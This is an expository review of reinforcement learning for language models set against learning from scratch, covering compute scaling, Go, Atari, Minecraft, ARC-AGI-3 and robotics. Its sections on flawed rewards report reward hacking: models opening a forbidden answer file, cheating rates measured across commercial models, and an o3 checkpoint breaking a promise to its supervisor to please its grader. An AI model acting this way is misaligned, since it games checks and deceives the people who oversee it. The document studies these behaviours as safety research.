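
Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning initially used so little compute. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute affects total training compute.

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Increase in total compute from ten times as much |
|---|---|
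| 1.6% (InstructGPT) | 14% |
| 5.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 47% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 100% | 450% |

Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can no longer increase its reinforcement learning compute tenfold without greatly increasing its total training compute. This part of Ord's argument is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the exact slope of the o1 charts.

The million-fold estimate is much less certain. It is based on one model and one exam, and a percentage score must flatten near 100%. Models also learned to use long answers well largely through reinforcement learning, so more training and longer thinking are not really alternatives. Better methods also change how much improvement a given amount of compute produces. xAI says its engineers made training for Grok 4 six times as compute-efficient.

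The objection about flattening scores also applies to Khatri and colleagues, who measured success on a fixed kind of problem. Developers can change the problems as a model improves. When Composer 2.5 began to get most of its training tasks right, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, some of which it made by deleting a feature from working software and having the model rebuild it. Cursor claims that scaling up reinforcement learning for coding brings predictable improvements, though its evidence is an internal benchmark.

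The loss curves of late 2026 allow a different check, because if two models predict text equally well after pretraining and one is much more capable, the difference must come from something other than pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to OpenAI's data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining scores, so he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during that period and the sample of unseen text is small.

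In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made a similar comparison across open reasoning models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. That half includes gains from longer thinking and from learning from other models' answers, as well as from reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

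These results suggest that the extra compute was worthwhile, but they mostly cover a period when reinforcement learning was still growing from a small base, so they provide little evidence of how much the next tenfold increase will help. Better pretraining still helps too. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's pretraining loss on code improved its results after reinforcement learning.

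### How researchers reread the cake

In December 2024, Lambert thought LeCun's picture of reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake had come true. The subtitle of Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* says the cherry "has finally been realized". The post discussed a new OpenAI service that let customers improve a model with rewards on their own tasks, using only dozens of examples. Lambert noted that self-supervised learning made up most of the cake, especially when measured in compute. Reinforcement learning was turning out to be better suited to fine-tuning a strong model than to learning from scratch. But he also asked whether reinforcement learning might outgrow this small role, since o1 already seemed to be doing better than LeCun had predicted.

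Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, said in May 2025 that reinforcement learning would eventually make up most of training. Speaking at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he showed it as a small addition to o1 and a larger one to o3, and drew its future share as a cherry bigger than the cake. He was describing OpenAI's plans and gave no measurements.

By 2026, in his lecture on reasoning models, Lambert allowed that with agents, reinforcement learning may use more than the cherry's share of compute, but he kept the cake as a description of the order of training. A model still learns first from text, then from worked examples, and then from rewards. Composer 1.5 fits this description well. Its post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, but could not have started without that pretraining.

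Pachocki's account in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) is closer to the original cake analogy than Roberts's is. He writes that pretraining creates the model's capabilities, and that developers then "elicit" them through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, though he concedes that new methods can blur the line between the stages. "Elicit" fits the results on standard mathematics tests better than those of the controlled experiments, in which models gained new abilities. A stage can take most of the compute and still only draw out existing abilities, so its share of compute doesn't show whether it creates new ones.

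### Rewards for predicting text

Three methods from 2025 make the usual order, in which reinforcement learning follows pretraining, less strict by using reinforcement learning on the kind of text used in pretraining. In each, the model generates reasoning before it predicts what comes next in the text. The reward is based on that text, so developers don't need a separate set of questions and answers.

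*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason about the next token in a document and rewards it for predicting correctly. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model this way on mathematical text, concentrating on tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the hardest group of test tokens, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the starting model predicting without reasoning first.

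Nvidia's *RLP* (2025) replaces the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. For a thought z written before the next token x, the reward is

log p(x | text so far, z) − log p₀(x | text so far)

where p is the model's probability after thinking and p₀ is the probability given by a slowly updated copy that does not think. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(2.5), or about 0.92. A thought that makes the correct token less likely earns a negative reward. The model therefore gets a signal from nearly every thought, even when the correct token remains unlikely. Applied to a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model, the method raised its average across a set of mathematics and science tests from 42.8% to 61.3%.

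Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data (RLPT), a 2025 method from Tencent, trains a model to predict a whole segment of text, such as the next sentence. A second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the original text, since a good prediction may use different words. RLPT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond by 8.1 points.

All three results came from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, and the methods take too much compute to replace next-token prediction on a full collection of text. If a model wrote a 500-token thought before each of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, it would generate 7.4 quadrillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as many as R1-Zero wrote.

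## Where does learning from scratch still do as well or better?

Some of the most famous results in reinforcement learning came from networks that started with random weights. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program of its day without seeing any games played by humans. Later agents learned Atari games from about two hours of play and found diamonds in Minecraft, also without human examples. So the lack of a human prior was not the only thing that held deep reinforcement learning back. But these agents practised one task at a time, mostly where practice was easy to get. In 2026 language models overtook them even at learning unfamiliar games, which had looked like a weakness of priors learned from text.

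### Go without human games

The original AlphaGo started with a human prior. It studied 30 million moves by expert players and then improved by playing against itself, according to Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with only the rules and random moves. It played 4.9 million training games in three days, while the earlier program had played 30 million over several months, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. AlphaGo Zero then beat the earlier program 100 games to 0. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reports that it also found advanced strategies that human players had missed for thousands of years.

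That match doesn't show that dropping the human games caused the win, because DeepMind had also improved the learning algorithm. A second match was a fairer test. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by imitating human games and had some hand-written knowledge of Go. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89 to 11. Kurenkov had argued that a program starting from human games could probably become just as strong. Master did not become as strong, but its hand-written knowledge may have held it back more than the human games did.

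DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but only to imitate experts. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was beating it within a day. Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, and a Go program can train directly to win.

AlphaGo Zero replaced human data with a better algorithm and a great deal of simulated play. David Silver, who led the project, concluded that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computing power. The reported drop from 48 processors to 4, which seems to support him, counts only the processors each program used in a match, and training took far more. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each training move, so at roughly 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games would have taken one machine over 12 years. DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines to finish in three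 days.

### Atari in two hours

Go has exact rules, so a program can look ahead by trying moves in its own copy of the game. An Atari agent cannot do this unless it learns how the game works. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game while playing it. One part of its network turns the screen into a compact internal state, and another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward will follow. Before each move, the agent searches through predicted continuations. It then trains its policy to prefer the moves the search favoured.

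An extra training signal helps the agent learn from little play. After each real move, training pushes the predicted state towards the state the network computes from the actual next screen, so the agent learns from every step, including those that bring no reward. This is self-supervised learning on data from the agent's own play.

EfficientZero reached a median of 116% of the human score across 26 games after two hours of play on each, and exceeded the human score on 14 of them. DQN's median on the same games was 96%, with 500 times as much data. Irpan had estimated that Rainbow needed 83 hours to reach a median of 100%, though on a larger set of 57 games. So, at least on these games, most of the gap that critics complained about in 2018 closed within about three years without any pretraining.

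But the 26 games exclude Montezuma's Revenge and other games in which random play almost never earns a point. EfficientZero's results are therefore stronger evidence that learning from scratch can be fast than that it can work with sparse rewards.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to simulated robots, using either joint readings or camera images as input. It beat DreamerV3, another agent that learns a model of its environment, by a large margin when data was limited. Its lead shrank as the agents collected more data, so the choice of algorithm matters most when data is hard to collect.

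### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and craft a better pickaxe. OpenAI's VPT agent learned to do this partly from recorded human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to learn it from scratch. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

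DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates, so each step in the real game yields many simulated training steps. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. This partly answers Irpan's complaint about unstable training, because earlier algorithms often needed retuning for each new task.

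DreamerV3 shows that agents can learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but it doesn't show that they can do so efficiently. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed of 20 steps per second, and the agents still found diamonds in only a small share of their games. The task was also easier than in the standard game, because crafting an item took a single action, blocks broke faster, and the agent earned a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond.

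Its successor, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), uses human play again. It learns a world model from recordings of people playing, then does all its reinforcement learning inside that model, without playing the real game during training. This matters for machines such as robots, which can damage themselves while practising. Dreamer 4 combined a smaller prior, learned from the game itself, with practice inside its world model, and it did better than an agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images with far more data and compute.

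### Unfamiliar games

A prior learned from text ought to help least in games that resemble nothing on the internet. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure general intelligence in machines, built a test from such games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and similarities to existing games. They assumed only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, collide and sometimes pursue goals.

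Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. An AI system's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer does not lower the score. The score therefore comes close to measuring sample efficiency on a new task, which Lake and colleagues compared on Frostbite.

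Learning from scratch did better in the early results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a contest held the summer before the full release. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%, while the best entry that used a language model scored 8.04%. StochasticGoose was a small convolutional network that used a simple form of reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those first. On one game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before learning what was clickable.

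However, StochasticGoose used almost 256,000 actions to complete 18 levels. The organisers also found that random search could beat some of the preview games, and they made the later games harder to solve by chance. According to an episode description from the podcast MLST, StochasticGoose's approach collapsed once the organisers added unseen games and scored efficiency.

Language models did no better at first. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that completed only the introductory level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two slightly newer models. Sometimes a model correctly identified what one action did but inferred the wrong rules for the whole game from it. Models also dropped correct hypotheses or kept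 wrong ones.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's announcements and leaderboard (ARC Prize, *Results*) with later scores for the standard set-up from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In that set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Most of the higher scores come from an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

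| Release, 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so weak players did not make the comparison easier. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

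Astra wrote notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. Its weights did not change. It learned each game in its context by forming and testing theories, which a network with random weights could not do. But thinking was expensive, and the best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus a small bonus.

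Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but do not prove that it happened. The games used for scoring were secret, so practice on similar games could teach a model how to explore but not the answers.

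The contest for programs that run offline changed in the same direction. ARC Prize reports that the top three entries in June 2026 all used open models pretrained on text or on text and images. Tufa Labs, which had earlier entered StochasticGoose, took first place with a program in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model investigated each game by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools hurt performance and credited its gains to better base models and to using images. By December, Tufa Labs had won the full contest with a score of 72.56%.

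Networks trained from scratch still do surprisingly well on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that show a few examples of a hidden rule. Faisal reports that one with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The previous year's contest winner had scored about 24% on the private leaderboard. But the best entry in 2026 reached 91.25% there.

### Walking and folding laundry

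In robotics, whether to start from random or pretrained weights depends heavily on the task. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zürich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in simulation, running thousands of copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

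Walking suits this approach because a simulator can model a robot's legs and the ground fairly well, and the reward can score every time step, for example by comparing the robot's speed with the speed requested. Developers vary friction, weight and terrain during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one version of the simulator. A language prior would add little, since text contains few useful instructions about how much torque to apply to a knee.

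Folding laundry is much harder to simulate. Cloth can bend in many ways, garments vary, and a robot may handle a shirt for minutes before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. The company Physical Intelligence therefore starts with a vision-language model, which has learned from text and images, and trains it to output robot movements by imitating people who operate robots remotely.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to this recipe with a model called π\*0.6. The robot attempts a task on its own, and a person sometimes steps in to correct it. A second network learns to predict how close each moment is to success. Training then labels each action good or bad, depending on whether it made the outcome better or worse than predicted, and the policy learns from both kinds of action and their labels. When the robot is working, it receives the "good" label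 and produces movements to match. The company reported that this more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

The training order is the same as for many language models, and for the same reason. Random movements would almost never fold a shirt, and a real robot can't make millions of attempts.

General language models now control robots too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 handles robot tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. It scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which had come out about two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and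 Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So a prior from text and images helps a robot choose what to do with objects, even if it helps little with balance.

### Conditions that favour a random start

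AlphaGo Zero, DreamerV3 and the walking robot could all practise at length in a simulator. EfficientZero needed far less play, but it learned its own model of the game and practised in that model. In each case a program could calculate the reward, and each trained network did one job. DreamerV3's settings also worked on new tasks, but the agent that found diamonds in Minecraft could not play Atari.

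An agent that learns from scratch starts with untrained network weights, but its reward and environment can still contain a lot of human knowledge. For these agents, people wrote the rules of Go into AlphaGo Zero's simulator, chose the twelve milestones for Minecraft and tuned the rewards for walking.

A prior is more valuable when fewer of these conditions hold. For example, no simulator reproduces an office, and no program can calculate exactly how good a legal memo is. ARC-AGI-3 has a different obstacle, which is that its scoring penalizes long practice. Its games run quickly on an ordinary computer and show clearly when a level is complete, so an agent could otherwise learn them from scratch. StochasticGoose did well when it could take hundreds of thousands of actions, but language models did better once each action counted against the score.

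### Is human data a limit or a start?

Silver and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that human data will eventually hold AI back. They say that developers have nearly used up the best of it, and that a system that imitates people cannot easily discover what people don't know. They give the example of an agent trained on the reasoning of people in earlier centuries who explained the world through spirits. It would inherit that explanation, and would have to test its ideas against the world to find a better one. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as a person's heart rate or a student's exam marks.

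One of their own examples still relies on human data, however. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This supports the claim that experience can go far beyond the human examples, but a human prior also made that experience possible.

Sutton took a harder line on Patel's podcast in September 2025, arguing that language models learn to say what a person would say but have no goal in the world to check it against. He said that starting with human knowledge and adding experience later has usually gone badly in the history of AI, reasonable as it sounds, because researchers became attached to the human knowledge and neglected methods that improve with more computing power. He would rather understand how an animal such as a squirrel learns.

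Karpathy replied to Sutton on the same podcast a few weeks later, comparing pretraining to a "crappy evolution" and arguing that animals don't start from scratch either. He also told Patel he doubts that animals use much reinforcement learning beyond simple motor skills, or that people use it to solve problems. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents, which produces a different kind of mind that Karpathy compares to a ghost. He would welcome a single algorithm that could learn everything from raw experience, but he isn't sure one exists.

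Patel supported his objection that evolution passes on little knowledge by pointing to the genome's small size. He put the human genome at about three gigabytes. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, so the genome holds about one bit for every 4,000 of them. Karpathy agreed that the compression was dramatic. But a newborn zebra's ability to run shows that a compact prior can still be powerful, and the size comparison gives no reason to expect that a network with random weights could match that prior.

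Human priors may be needed only temporarily, as they were in Go, where developers first imitated people, then added reinforcement learning, and finally dropped the imitation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions, but it still started from a pretrained model. It brought worked examples back for R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 learned without the human recordings that VPT had relied on, but Dreamer 4 used such recordings again to avoid practising in the real game.

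Programs may never be able to learn human language without human examples. The rules of Go define a win completely, so two programs can discover good play without any human games, but only people's usage defines good English. Programs that talked only to each other might invent a language that served their purposes, but rewarding them for success would not make it readable to people. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a proof checker or a set of tests can judge a result without reference to human writing. If developers ever replace most of the human prior, they will probably do it first in those fields, though a person would still have to state the problems and understand the answers.

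## Which of the old complaints did pretraining leave standing?

Besides slow learning, Irpan complained in 2018 that rewards were hard to design, that agents got stuck in poor strategies, that training succeeded or failed by luck, and that agents could seldom apply what they learned to other tasks. Pretraining has eased the last three problems without removing them. It has also made rewards easier to write, but models still exploit flawed ones, and they can use information about how tests work to cheat in ways an Atari agent could not.

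Irpan's complaint that deep reinforcement learning had few practical uses is also out of date. He struggled to name any and came up with two Google projects, one of which reduced power use in data centres. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models that millions of people use.

### Flawed rewards

Irpan wrote that a reward must capture exactly what the designer wants, because an agent will exploit any gap. One team wanted a robot arm to lift a red block, so it rewarded the arm for the height of the block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. Designers could close such loopholes by rewarding only the finished task, but then the agent often earned no reward to learn from. The alternative was to keep adding and adjusting reward terms by hand, which Irpan called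 "a very unfulfilling fight".

Pretraining makes this choice easier. A model that already solves some problems can learn from a sparse reward, so developers can reward a correct final answer or a passing test, often without hand-tuned partial credit. For qualities that no program can check, such as a helpful tone, they can train a reward model on people's preferences, as Ziegler and colleagues did with 5,000 comparisons.

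Some goals still cannot be checked quickly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in antiquity that the Earth moves around the sun. His critics replied that nearby stars would then seem to shift position over the year. They do, but nobody measured the shift until 1838. Reinforcement learning needs a reward much sooner than that, and a reward based on what experts believed at the time would have favoured the wrong theory.

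A sensible starting policy does not prevent a model from exploiting the reward either. In one of Irpan's examples, Salesforce researchers took a summarising model already trained on examples and used reinforcement learning to raise its ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. The new model got the highest score of any version, but its summaries broke down into fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race." The researchers used a different model in the end.

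In a November 2026 experiment, the interpretability company Goodfire gave small language models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that, with ordinary rewards for right answers, the models learned during training to cheat by opening the file almost every time. Goodfire then added a probe, a tiny model that detects a chosen concept in the larger model's internal activity, and used its signal to penalise cheating. The company says this sharply reduced cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

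Commercial models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All these models were pretrained on text, so pretraining alone does not determine how much a model cheats.

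Even the lowest rate adds up over a working day. If an agent has 100 independent opportunities to cheat and takes each one 0.8% of the time, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. Alex Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). The boat in the racing game hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. A language model can also seek reward without hacking it. It might notice that it could fake a test result, decide that the grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. A low rate of cheating therefore does not show that a model has stopped thinking about its grader.

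A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the developer or users wanted the opposite. It trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then did what its own documents said the grader wanted, the model was reward-seeking.

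The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads a strange grading rule in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but did poorly on a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

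| Stage of the run | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. The late version mostly followed the grader's preference, and so went against its developer's. In one transcript, it broke a promise after recalling that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure and reasoning that the grader only runs tests.

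The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers examined other explanations, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the change.

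The effect may not appear in every model. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on the open model Olmo 3 and could not. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the habit to form, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. The o3 result also comes from unfinished versions of the model that OpenAI did not release.

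### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Nobody rewarded o3 for thinking about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a trait can spread with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let w be the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals

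Δ = Cov(w, s)

where the covariance is an average over the answers the model gave before the update. The trait becomes more common if answers that show it gain probability on average, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model answers 25% of questions correctly and mentions the grader in 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, which is 15% of answers overall. If training triples the share of right answers to 75% and changes nothing else, the model will mention the grader in 25% of answers, even if mentioning it does nothing to make an answer right. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, *Trait Hitchhiking* found that, as expected, traits that went along with good actions spread under GRPO and traits that went along with bad ones declined.

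Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Task variety may be one of these pressures. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments.

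The variety of environments affects which strategy training reinforces most. Roughly, if 5% of 10,000 successful attempts come from working out what the grader wants, and the rest from tricks that each suit a single environment, then training in 10 environments reinforces each trick 950 times and grader reasoning 500 times. With 1,000 environments, training reinforces each trick fewer than 10 times but grader reasoning still 500 times.

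This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for narrow skills. The toy model also suggests that a good prior gives limited protection. If a model is less likely to think about rewards at the start, it takes more variety for reward-seeking to become dominant, but in the toy model enough variety always overcame a low starting probability. Real developers might notice and correct the habit before then.

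### Attempts that become too similar

Irpan thought agents got stuck in poor habits more often than they found clever loopholes. One simulated two-legged robot was supposed to learn to run but ended up moving along on its back. It had probably discovered that falling forward earned a little reward, then that a flip earned more. An agent learns only from what it currently does, so once the robot had practised moving this way, it had little chance of discovering normal running.

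A pretrained model rarely begins anywhere so absurd, but it can still settle on one approach too early, a problem researchers call entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. Suppose a model tries algebra on 80% of geometry problems and a diagram on the other 20%, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. If algebra earns more reward on the training problems, reinforcement learning makes it more common, which leaves the model even fewer diagrams to learn from. Once the model uses algebra 99.9% of the time, entropy has fallen to 0.01 bits.

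Now suppose a problem can be solved only with a diagram, and that diagrams work 30% of the time. Before training, a group of 16 attempts had a 63% chance of including a success. Afterwards the chance is 0.5%, because the model can still draw the diagram but hardly ever does. Nearly every group fails completely, so the model learns nothing from it.

Low entropy does no harm if the model has settled on the right method, so developers want to slow the decline without making the model choose at random. Some add a bonus for varied answers, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained on a single problem. Others change the clipping rule, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The DAPO team raised the upper limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability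 faster.

### Random seeds and rounding errors

Irpan ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings on perhaps the simplest control task available, balancing a pendulum. Seven runs worked and three failed. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. An agent that happened to find good actions early improved quickly, while one that didn't might learn nothing.

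Pretraining reduces this role of luck, because a model that already succeeds sometimes does not have to find its first reward by chance. Bansal and colleagues found that some runs failed because of the random seed alone, but those runs started from models at a very early stage of pretraining. With a stronger starting model, training can be predictable. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 language models and 10 algorithms and found that the most important part of the weight change grew almost linearly. By extrapolating from early training, they sped training up by as much as 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

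Luck still affects measured results. The AIME has only 30 problems a year. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, its score on a single pass has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Two passes by the same model would differ by 10 points or more about half the time, and many reported improvements are no larger than that. Real scores vary less, because models nearly always solve some problems and almost never solve others. Averaging 64 attempts per problem cuts the standard deviation to about 1 point, but it does not show how much the result would change if researchers repeated the training with a new seed, which few can afford to do for a large model.

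Language models have also brought a new source of instability. Developers usually generate the attempts with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. The two programs round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO therefore learns from attempts sampled from a slightly different policy than the one it is updating.

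These errors can accumulate over a long answer. If the programs disagree by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 6,000-token answer differ by a factor of about 400. If the errors are random, most cancel out and the typical difference is about 8%. Rare tokens are more sensitive because a tiny absolute error can double or halve their probability. Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the performance ceiling, which suggests that such errors matter in practice.

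Irpan cites a 2018 study that found that two implementations of the same algorithm could perform differently with the same settings. Language model training now often combines two implementations in a single run.

### How far the learning reaches

Agents in 2018 often learned skills that failed outside the exact conditions of their training. Irpan describes an experiment in which researchers trained five pairs of agents to play laser tag, using the same algorithm but different random seeds. Each agent played well against its own partner but badly against agents from other pairs.

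Yao wrote in *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes". Ashvin Nair, who has worked on reinforcement learning for language models, thinks it does not generalize beyond the distribution of tasks used in training. The two claims are partly about different things, since Yao largely means that one recipe works on many kinds of task once developers train for them, while Nair means tasks they did not train for.

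An OpenAI study directly measured transfer between domains, though more of behaviour than of skill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as honesty and admitting uncertainty. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training only on health conversations also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere, and training without health or science conversations still improved health scores.

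Honesty may transfer unusually well because a model can apply it to almost any conversation without learning new facts. Skills seem to depend more on what the model knows. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment with word problems, a skill trained with reinforcement learning transferred to a second setting only if the model had seen enough of that setting in pretraining. That partly supports both Yao and Nair, since learning can generalize well beyond the training tasks, but mainly to areas that pretraining has covered.

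### Safety arguments about a reward-maximiser

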